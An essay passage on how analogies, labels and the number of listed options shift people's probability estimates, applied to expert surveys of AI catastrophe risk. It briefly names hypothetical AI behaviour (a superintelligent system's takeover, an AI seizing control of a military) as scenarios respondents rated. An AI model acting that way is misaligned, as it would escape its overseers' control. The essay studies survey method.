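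So experience in a field doesn't make people immune to an irrelevant comparison. But the coaches were judging hypothetical players from short descriptions, and their knowledge of football couldn't tell them more about those players. They may also have taken the comparison as a hint that the writer thought highly of the player, which would make their higher ratings more reasonable. None of the participants gave a probability, and with 32 professionals in all, the studies can show that such an effect exists but give only a rough idea of its size.

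### Crime as a beast or a virus

The most famous experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked people how to deal with rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Some read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, and others that it was a virus. Both groups received the same crime statistics, as Boroditsky explained in WNYC Studios' *Does Metaphorical Framing Really Work?*. Poetry Foundation's *Context, Baby* (2011) reports that 482 students took part and that the beast was described as "preying on the city" and the virus as "infecting" it.

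Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read about crime as a beast were more likely to want more police, while those who read about it as a virus were more likely to want to find the causes and treat them through social reform. A single metaphor could produce larger differences of opinion than those that already existed between Democrats and Republicans. Participants didn't notice its influence, and explained their choices by pointing to the crime figures, which were identical in both versions.

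This last finding matters for expert elicitation, where recording the experts' reasons is a standard safeguard. A record of the reasons in the Addison experiment would have shown two groups citing the same numbers for different conclusions, with no mention of beasts or viruses.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, repeated the test but had participants choose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, disputed the metaphor's effect. They argued that the design left room for other explanations and ran four follow-up experiments. They varied whether other words in the text supported the metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also measured participants' political preferences before the reading. They found that the metaphor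 had no effect, but that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more.

That finding can't explain why readers of the beast and virus versions differed in the earlier studies, since both groups had read about crime. But it shows that a text's subject alone can change opinions, so an experimenter who only compared people before and after they read about a "crime beast" would wrongly attribute the change to the metaphor.

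The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They used three tasks to check how people currently saw crime and the available answers, then ran two new experiments. They reported that public opinion about crime had shifted and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. Christmann and Göhring (2016) independently repeated the 2011 study in German and reproduced the main effect, according to FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

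Most plausibly, the effect is real but modest, and it depends on the wording and on what people already think about crime. It might also be stronger when people have to propose their own solution, as in the 2011 study, than when they pick from a list. Even a strong effect on the solutions people favor would be little evidence of an effect on their probability estimates. Calling crime a "beast" suggests hunting it down, but neither "beast" nor "virus" suggests a number. A reader could switch from wanting more police to wanting better schools without changing their estimate of next year's crime rate.

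### When the answer is a percentage

Ghilani and colleagues did collect percentages, from 1,282 people in four experiments about real political events. In the first two, participants read a lesson saying either that the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped to cause the Second World War, or that giving in to Hitler at Munich in 1938 had. They then read an invented newspaper article in which the United States took either a hard or a soft line toward Iran over its nuclear programme.

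Next they divided 100 percentage points among three things Iran might do within five years: use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, use it for military purposes, or give it up. The researchers subtracted the military percentage from the civilian one, so a higher score meant a more hopeful forecast. If the lessons carried over, readers of the Munich text should have worried more about the soft line, and readers of the Versailles text should have worried more about the hard one.

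In the larger of the two experiments, with 392 people in Britain, this did not happen on average. The soft line scored about 6 points better than the hard one among those who had read about Versailles, and about 7 points better among those who had read about Munich, although the lesson of Munich is that a soft line ends in disaster. The earlier experiment, with 132 students, showed the expected pattern, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance.

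The third experiment kept the historical event the same and changed only its lesson. All 361 participants read about American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some then read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others that they had prevented something worse. Participants then forecast whether Italy's part in the military campaign against the Islamic State would succeed. According to the paper's text, those who read that the strikes had backfired were more pessimistic by about 4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, a statistically significant difference. But according to the unadjusted averages in the paper's table, they were more optimistic by about 8 points. The averages in the text are adjusted for participants' earlier expectations, but those were nearly equal in the two groups, so the adjustment is unlikely to explain the reversal. Until the discrepancy is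 resolved, the result deserves little weight. The lesson made no detectable difference to how likely participants thought a terrorist attack in Italy was.

In the fourth experiment, 397 people read that an independence referendum in Kosovo had been either a major or a minor cause of the war there, and then forecast the future of Catalonia after its own referendum. The two groups' forecasts did not detectably differ. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that even a minor causal role may have been enough to make people worry, in which case both groups' forecasts would have shifted together and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

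The researchers combined the four results using a standardised difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The overall effect was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.24 among people who reported knowing little about the current event and close to zero among those who reported knowing a lot. In the British experiment the typical spread was about 39 points, so an effect of 0.24 would change the score by about 9 points, the same as moving 4 or 5 percentage points from "civilian" to "military".

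These results support the prediction that features carry over more strongly for people who know less, at least when all four experiments are pooled. The fourth experiment, the only one to test knowledge with factual questions, showed no such pattern. Another prediction failed, because in the third experiment people who thought the comparison was sound were no more affected by it than people who didn't. Ghilani and colleagues note that earlier studies also found effects on people who saw no similarity between the cases. That could mean features carry over without people noticing, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a listener's rejection of the analogy no longer counts as evidence against an effect.

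The effect also appeared consistently only when the percentages had to add up to 100. Ghilani and colleagues think this rule forces people to choose between outcomes they would otherwise call equally likely. If so, an analogy's effect might be more likely to show up in the Delphi study described in the first section, because its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm.

### An analogy is also an argument

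An analogy may persuade listeners partly by showing that the speaker has a reason, whatever past case it cites. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, separated this effect from that of the analogy itself in three experiments with 4,444 Americans, who read about a president justifying a foreign policy decision in one of several ways. A historical analogy raised the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with no analogy. It was more persuasive than an appeal to gut feeling, but no more persuasive than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. Much of the 7.4-point increase may therefore come from hearing any sensible reason.

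Blair and colleagues also say that earlier evidence mostly pointed to weak effects or none. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) fits that pattern. People in four countries read extracts from real speeches that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had tailored to each country. The British extracts recalled the Second World War, the American ones Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September, and the German and Israeli ones the Holocaust. Readers in every country had emotional reactions that matched the comparison, but support for aid to Ukraine rose only in Israel. An analogy can evidently evoke the feelings attached to an old event without changing most people's judgements.

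Similarly, someone who hears AI compared to nuclear weapons may feel more dread and still give the same probability. To show that the analogy itself caused a higher estimate, an experiment would need a second group that heard an equally good argument without the analogy.

### Arms races, robots and other names for AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put arms-race messages to 2,000 Americans for a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. As they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

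- an official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead
- the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war
- the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity

Participants then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Of the three messages, only Musk's had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%, in the report's words. Hawking's message also warned of a catastrophic war but had no clear effect. Three messages and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so a single success is weak evidence that the warning works in general.

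More importantly, even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of further arguments within that category. Nobody read about the same rivalry under another name, such as a trade contest or a scientific competition, so the results don't reveal what difference the category made.

It does give some evidence about whether people accept the whole story that comes with a category. In the standard story of an arms race, building more weapons makes cooperation harder, so people who accept it should tend to support either more military AI or more cooperation, but not both. Yet the answers on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale where −1 would mean perfect opposition. Many people who had just read about an arms race wanted both. With Musk's message, which warned of the danger explicitly, the correlation was still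 only −0.12. People who read the phrase "arms race" apparently did not adopt the reasoning that usually goes with it, and the explicit warning changed this only a little.

In a test of simpler labels, also reported by GovAI, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. The wording made no significant difference, but about four in five respondents agreed with the statement, which left little room for a label to raise the figure. Respondents may also not have read closely enough to notice the label, since answers to a question about whether AI would create or destroy jobs were much the same for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

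Labels did matter a lot when people had to say what belonged under them. Zhang and Dafoe showed respondents ten products and technologies and asked which used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with each person seeing only one of the four terms. The term significantly changed how often people picked every item except social robots, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. Respondents didn't have to reason by analogy here; they understood the terms to cover different things.

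This is the clearest effect of a label in any of the AI experiments, and it could change a probability estimate without changing the forecaster's view of the world. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance that a fault in factory machinery kills 50 people this decade and a 1% chance that a chatbot contributes to such an event. Asked about "a disaster caused by automation", they may count both. Asked about "a disaster caused by AI", they may count only the chatbot. The first answer could be up to four times the second.

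### Describing AI as a person or as a program

Many critics of the AI industry worry about language that makes software sound like a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, the 2026 experiment mentioned in the first section, carefully tests that worry. Of its 815 American participants, 718 read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. The pages came in two versions that gave the same facts in different words. In one version, nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

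Before and after reading, participants answered questions on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers analysed the answers using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But for language models alone, which are the systems most of the debate is about, the evidence was inconclusive on loss of control, the measure closest to catastrophic risk.

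The other 97 participants read openly alarming articles, one of which warned that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, and they had less confidence in safety testing. A single session, averaging 38 minutes, was therefore long enough to change some opinions, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the weak effect of person-like wording. The alarming articles contained arguments as well as comparisons, so the changes can't be attributed to the nuclear analogy. Even these articles produced no clear change in views about losing control of AI.

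The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on communication, reported somewhat larger effects from its metaphors in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds, while a comparison group read nothing. One message said that society's biases are "often echoed in AI results". On its own, this echo metaphor raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which was not statistically significant. A version that added a passage about powerful people controlling AI produced a statistically significant increase of 6.5%. A different metaphor, in which AI amplifies bias, lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%.

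These messages stated outright that AI can be biased and cause harm, and participants then said whether they agreed. An effect of a few percent is about what one would expect from telling people this, with or without a metaphor. To measure the metaphor's effect, the institute would have needed a group that read the same claims in plain words. The version about power had a larger effect, which also suggests that the added content did more than the echo.

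One part of the FrameWorks Institute's work comes closer to changing what kind of thing people think AI is. The institute recommends describing AI as a computer program that finds patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In its interviews and focus groups, some people first said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that it has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as a technology that people control.

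These participants were not randomly assigned to hear a different description, and in the focus groups they also heard one another. The description also gave them new information, or at least a new assertion. If someone feared a takeover because they believed AI has a mind of its own, it was consistent to worry less after dropping that belief. An expert is less likely to respond this way. Whether people could lose control of an AI system depends on what the system does, and someone who already thinks about the risk in those terms can accept that the system isn't conscious without changing their estimate.

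### A crisis scenario and 42 people

Only one of the AI experiments collected probabilities after changing what people had in mind. In the 2025 pilot study *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, posted on the forum LessWrong, 42 members of the forum's Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half, chosen at random, first read a scenario in which they were the American president. In it, advisers told them that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military, and recommended an immediate strike. Of this group, 38% authorised the strike.

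| Event within 100 years | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario. A simple test of the four together gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect.

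This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers can shift an average by several points. Suppose individual estimates typically varied by 25 points around the average, which would be normal for a question this open. The 9-point difference on weapons would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point fall to a 24-point rise. With that much variation, the experiment would have needed about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 7 points. The four questions also provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would, because someone who expects the two countries to agree on weapons probably expects them to agree on inspections too. If the combined test treated the answers as independent, it overstated the strength of the result.

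The result leans towards the scenario making cooperation seem more likely, even though it describes a race in which one side hides its plans and the other considers bombing it. If people had simply carried these features over to the future, they should have thought cooperation less likely. Perhaps a vivid picture of war made cooperation seem more necessary, and people then judged it more likely. If a larger study confirmed this, it would mean that nobody can predict how an analogy affects a probability just by listing the features of the familiar case, because people also think about how others would respond to the danger.

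### From the public to experts

The results suggest that a comparison has most influence when people know little about the thing they are judging. Gilovich's football players and Thibodeau and Boroditsky's city were invented, so participants had only a short text to go on. Ghilani and colleagues used real events and found an effect mainly among people who hadn't followed the news about them. They suggest that using real events is one reason they found that knowledge mattered when earlier experiments had not. By 2026, Americans reading about chatbots already had plenty of opinions and experience, and a change of wording hardly affected them.

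AI researchers know far more about AI than any of these participants, so labels and analogies should affect them less when the question is about current systems. An engineer who has watched agents fail for years is unlikely to change an estimate of how often they delete the wrong files because someone calls the problem a virus. But the same engineer has no experience of an AI catastrophe in 2070. On that question, an expert may be more like the coach who had long experience of the sport but only a paragraph about an invented player. Ghilani and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own result, since experienced policymakers are known for relying on historical analogies.

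The experiments also tested only brief exposure to someone else's comparison, whereas an expert's own category may have formed over a career. A security researcher who has thought of software in terms of attackers for 20 years won't stop after spending half an hour with an article about pandemics. The weak effects in these experiments are some evidence that a phrase in a questionnaire won't move experts much, but they are no evidence that experts' own categories are harmless. The randomised texts that Field gave to AI experts, described in the first section, have the same limitation.

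Probability estimates can also change when attitudes don't. Someone can keep ticking "agree" to the statement that humans may lose control of AI while their estimate of a catastrophe rises from 2% to 6%, because the answer scale can't record the difference.

How much a shift matters also depends on the size of the original estimate. When Ghilani and colleagues found an effect among less knowledgeable people, it was equivalent to moving 4 or 5 percentage points from one outcome to another. That is a small change on a question about Iran, where each of the main outcomes has a substantial chance. But the median AI researcher in ESPAI put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, and the same shift would nearly double that estimate or almost eliminate it. Effects may well shrink as probabilities get smaller, so that a shift of 5 points at 40% becomes a shift of half a point at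 4%. Nobody in these experiments estimated the chance of a rare catastrophe, so the results don't show whether this happens.

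## How listing more categories raises the total

A survey can divide a catastrophe into several categories, ask for the probability of each, and leave readers to add up the answers. The sum is often larger than the answer people give to a single question about the whole, though the two would be equal if people judged probabilities consistently. Listing more categories can therefore make experts seem to think AI is more dangerous.

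### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Suppose an expert gives the hospital event from the first section a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2030. A researcher then asks the same expert about each possible cause: a defect in the agent, criminals who hijack it, and anything else. The expert answers 1.5%, 1% and 1%. The causes don't overlap and they cover every way the event could happen, so the answers should add up to 2%, but they add up to 3.5%.

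Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that a person can find for it. Someone who weighs a hypothesis A against its alternative B gives A a probability of

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. If the hospital event has a support of 2 and its absence has 98, the answer is 2%. Unpacking means replacing a broad event with a list of the specific ways in which it could happen. It tends to add support, because "criminals hijack the agent" may call up memories of ransomware attacks that "a disaster at several hospitals" did not. If the three causes have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, and the other side stays near 98 each time, the expert will give roughly the three answers above.

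Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that people give an event a lower probability when the alternatives to it are listed separately. An expert who has just read about things that could prevent the deaths, such as backup generators and staff who can work on paper, is likely to give the hospital event a lower probability. The estimates for the parts also exceeded the estimate for the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100 would end a certain way.

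The theory implies that a person's probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the two sometimes add up to more and sometimes to less.

Experts make similar mistakes about their own subjects. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest in experts who readily considered many points of view, a habit that Tetlock otherwise linked to better forecasts. Someone who can imagine many routes to a catastrophe may find each plausible.

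### Reminders and separate answers

Listing more categories may raise the total because lists remind people of things they had overlooked. In *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (2005), Fox, Bardolet and Lieb trace this idea to a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. In that study, novices and experts judged the likely causes of a fault, such as a car failing to start. Some saw a diagram with a branch for each cause, such as a dead battery, and a last branch for "all other causes". Others saw the same diagram with some branches missing.

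Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see the full diagram give the ignition system 20% and "all other causes" 10%. If the ignition branch is removed, "all other causes" should rise to 30%, because it now includes ignition failures. In the study, "all other causes" rose by less than it should have, and people gave the rest of the ignition system's probability to the causes still listed. Most researchers concluded that people didn't think of the causes missing from the diagram.

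Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that forgetting could not be the whole explanation. In one experiment, people judged how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would next top *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. Some read a version that named the rivals (Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school), but this reminder didn't raise their estimates. When people had to give each rival its own probability, however, the total rose significantly. Forgetting can't explain that increase, because the reminder alone had not raised estimates.

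If AI experts respond in the same way, a question about "a catastrophe from AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control" will get much the same answer as a question about "a catastrophe from AI". The answers to separate questions about misuse, accident and loss of control could add up to much more. Naming less obvious dangers in the single question may raise its answer, because an expert could have forgotten them.

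### The pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen think that a person facing a list starts by giving every option the same probability, then adjusts for what they know about each one, but not far enough. This produces partition dependence, a pull of people's judgements toward an equal share for each option. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* turns the idea into a weighted mix, which in its simplest form is

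stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w) × equal share

If w is 1, the list has no effect, and if w is 0, the person ignores what they know and divides the probability evenly among the listed options. An event's equal share is the number of listed options that make it up, divided by the total number of options.

Suppose an expert believes that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance, and w is 0.7. If the only options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the expert will answer 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50% = 16.4%. With a longer list of options, the same belief can produce a very different answer.

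| Options on the list | Equal share for an AI catastrophe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, and one alternative | 50% | 16.4% |
| AI catastrophe, and nine alternatives | 10% | 4.4% |
| Nine kinds of AI catastrophe, and "none" | 90% | 28.4% in total |

Splitting a catastrophe into more categories therefore raises the total probability experts give it, while splitting the alternatives lowers it. A survey designer who adds options only to be thorough can still change that total by a factor of six.

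Fox and Clemen tested this on members of the Decision Analysis Society, who are academics and practitioners in the field. Members estimated how large the society would be in five years by giving a probability to each of five ranges. Half of them saw four ranges at or below 1,000 members and one above, while the other half saw one range covering everything up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

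Knowing more about a subject reduced the tendency to give every listed option the same probability, but did not remove it. Fox and Clemen asked business students how likely each of two stock indexes was to end the year at 4,000 or below. One version of the question covered that range with one of its four options, and the other covered it with three of the four. For the Jakarta index, about which the typical student knew nothing, the median estimates were 25% and 75%, exactly what equal probabilities for each option would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, they were 25% and 50%.

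Even the wording of a single question can suggest how many possibilities to consider. Fox and Rottenstreich asked some undergraduates how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which sounds like a question with two possible answers. Their median answer was 30%. Others were asked how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, which brings seven days to mind, and their median answer was 15%.

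Two versions of a question give two median answers, which are enough to solve the formula for both unknowns. The right-hand column shows how much weight the equal share would need to explain each gap.

| Event | Equal shares in the two versions | Median answers | Weight on the equal share (1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The society has more than 1,000 members | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% and 50% | 15% and 30% | 0.42 |
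| NASDAQ ends the year at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.50 |
| The Jakarta index ends the year at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1.00 |

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's five studies with 603 Americans and called the result "mostly successful". But the effects were weaker than in the originals, and they found no consistent support for one of the judgement questions or for the study in which people chose between bets. The weights in the table may therefore be somewhat too high, at least for questions that only imply a list.

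In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) analysed two sets of expert survey answers and found that people also drift toward the answers they gave to earlier questions. The order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same screen affected the amount of bias, but careful design did not eliminate it.

### Five outcomes or two

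ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers from the first section, offers a rough way to apply the formula to AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 2,704 researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average they gave the worst outcome 9%. Some of the same researchers were also asked directly for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and their average answer was 16.2%.

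If the number of options were the only difference between the questions, the 7.2-point gap between the average answers would come from the 30-point gap between the equal shares, which are 20% with five outcomes and 50% with yes or no. The weight on the equal share, 1 − w, would then be 7.2/30, or 0.24. The equal share would contribute 4.8 points of the 9% answer. The remaining 4.2 points would be 0.76 times the average belief, so that belief would be about 5.5%, lower than the average answer to either question.

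The two questions are about different events, so little can be concluded from how close the weight of 0.24 is to the 0.25 for the decision analysts. The direct question includes disasters that AI causes before machines can do every task, while the five-outcome question assumes they already can. Some researchers may see disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad, which would lower their answer to the five-outcome question. Others may count a lasting dictatorship as extremely bad even if humanity survives, which would raise theirs.

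The median answer was 5% for both questions, which is another problem for this explanation. With a weight of 0.24 on the equal share, even a researcher who thought extinction was impossible would answer 12% to a yes-or-no question. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the pull toward the equal share can't have been that strong on everyone. Perhaps it moved a minority a long way, such as people who had no idea and answered 50%, or perhaps it weakens as a person's belief approaches zero. The formula was built from questions about temperatures and stock indexes, where answers near zero are less common, so it may not work well for very small probabilities.

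The previous round of the survey fits the explanation less well. In 2022 the averages were 14% for the question with five outcomes and 15.7% for the direct one, although the number of options was the same as in 2023. From these averages, the formula gives a weight of 0.06 on the equal share and an average belief of 13.6%, more than twice the 2023 estimate. It seems unlikely that researchers' beliefs fell that much in about a year while their answers to the direct question hardly changed. But only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, so its average has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the true gap between the two questions could have been much larger.

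### Twenty-four risks, one question each

In 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed people who work on AI safety and governance about several scenarios for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents judged how likely each scenario was, assuming that AI had caused such a catastrophe. A longer list could therefore change how they divided the risk among scenarios, but not how large they thought the total risk was.

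The 2026 Delphi study from the University of Queensland and MIT did not have this protection. Its experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm separately for each risk, so their answers for different risks did not have to fit under a common total. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

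Saeri and colleagues found their experts through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. The number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The first of three rounds was in September 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The 10% figures assume "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue existing practices but add no safeguards aimed at AI.

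"Catastrophic" had a broad meaning. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the online version of the data, lists ten kinds of harm with a threshold for each:

- physical harm: more than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence
- infrastructure: collapse across a continent or the world, such as several countries without power
- property: at least $100 billion of destruction
- financial loss: at least $100 billion
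- environment: devastation of a continent, or worse
- toxic or malicious content: social breakdown, such as civil wars or a general inability to tell what is true
- differential treatment: systemic oppression around the world
- human and civil rights: complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe affecting millions
- democracy: global collapse, or authoritarian rule that nobody can undo
- privacy: a total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy

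If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest severity level that any of those harms reached. A financial loss of $100 billion therefore counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

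The definition makes some answers easier to understand. Experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. One expert explained that large models would continue to consume energy and strain resources. It is easier to imagine this causing $100 billion of damage by 2030 than devastating a continent.

The count of 18 is also imprecise. False information, for example, averaged 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different group of similar experts could have put it below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across it.

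### Combining the eighteen risks

The chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 risks of 10% each depends on how the risks are related, though a reader who sees the list may conclude that a catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the same underlying event produced all 18 catastrophes or none, the chance would be only 10%. The risks can't all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 180%.

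Even a small shared cause lowers the total. For example, there might be a 20% chance that the world handles AI badly in general, in which case each risk has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it handles AI well and none of them does. Each risk still has a 10% chance, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now almost exactly 20%, because catastrophes happen only if the world handles AI badly, and in that case at least one is almost certain.

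The overlap between the study's categories, noted in the first section, can also inflate the sum. If a hastily released and unregulated model helped somebody make a biological weapon, experts could count the resulting deaths four times, under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating their result as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask experts for that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The warning is in a footnote, so a reader who sees only the headline will miss it.

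The experts' answers set a minimum for the total. They gave dangerous capabilities alone an average of 21.5%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of a particular one. So if one person held all of the panel's average beliefs, their total would be between 21.5% and 100%. Nothing else in the published averages narrows that range.

Partition dependence could also have inflated the individual answers. Each question had five levels of harm, so the equal share for "catastrophic" was 20%. If the experts were as susceptible as the decision analysts, with a weight of 0.25 on the equal share, each answer would be three-quarters of the expert's actual belief plus 5 percentage points. An expert who believed that a risk had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe would say 5.75%. Over 24 such risks, the answers would add up to 138 percentage points, while the actual beliefs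 would add up to 24.

Nobody has measured this effect in the Delphi study, and it would not change all the results equally. An expert who already put the chance at about 20% would feel no pull, so the figures for weapons and dangerous capabilities could be close to what the experts believed. The effect matters most for the lowest answers. No risk received less than 5%, even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions. A pull of this size could explain that, but so could experts being worried about everything they study.

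The later rounds probably didn't correct the problem. Seeing other experts' answers and reasons can expose a misunderstanding or an eccentric estimate, but if the format had pushed everyone's estimates upward, each expert would have found that the others broadly agreed. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged.

### One event, one question

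In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI-related harm as a single event, as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

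Experts also estimated when the event would happen if it happened at all, and gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives roughly 15%. This is an approximation, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so the hospital event is close to what they had in mind.

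The two surveys' estimates seem to conflict, but the surveys differ in so many ways that neither group is necessarily inconsistent. LEAP's death threshold is 50 and the Delphi survey's is a million, while both set the financial threshold at $100 billion. The LEAP event should therefore be much more likely, yet its 15% is lower than the 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone.

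| | Delphi study | LEAP harm event |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | any of ten kinds, including loss of privacy and democracy | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage |
| What has to happen | harm from a particular risk over five years | one AI-driven event |
| Period | to late 2030 | by 2031, calculated from a forecast to 2050 |
| Assumption about policy | no new safeguards aimed at AI | none stated |
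| Summary of the answers | mean | product of two medians |
| People answering | AI risk specialists, each on risks they knew about | a standing panel of AI experts |

The difference between one event and five years of harm may matter most. The Delphi question did not limit the harm to a single event, so an expert could reasonably add up many smaller losses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion in the United States alone. Most of that may have nothing to do with AI, but an expert who expects AI to make fraud much worse could expect losses to reach the catastrophic threshold without any single catastrophe.

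The choice between means and medians could also explain much of the gap, since the two differed by a factor of three in ESPAI's direct question. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the Delphi study's median might be well below its published mean.

The panels differed as well. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study. They add that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is little reassurance because an estimate of 10% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 1% to 100%.

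To test the list's effect fairly, researchers would give one group of experts the 24 questions and a similar group a single question about the same harms, period and policies. Neither survey did this, so the difference between their results can't show how much of the Delphi total comes from asking 24 questions instead of one.

### When the longer list is more accurate

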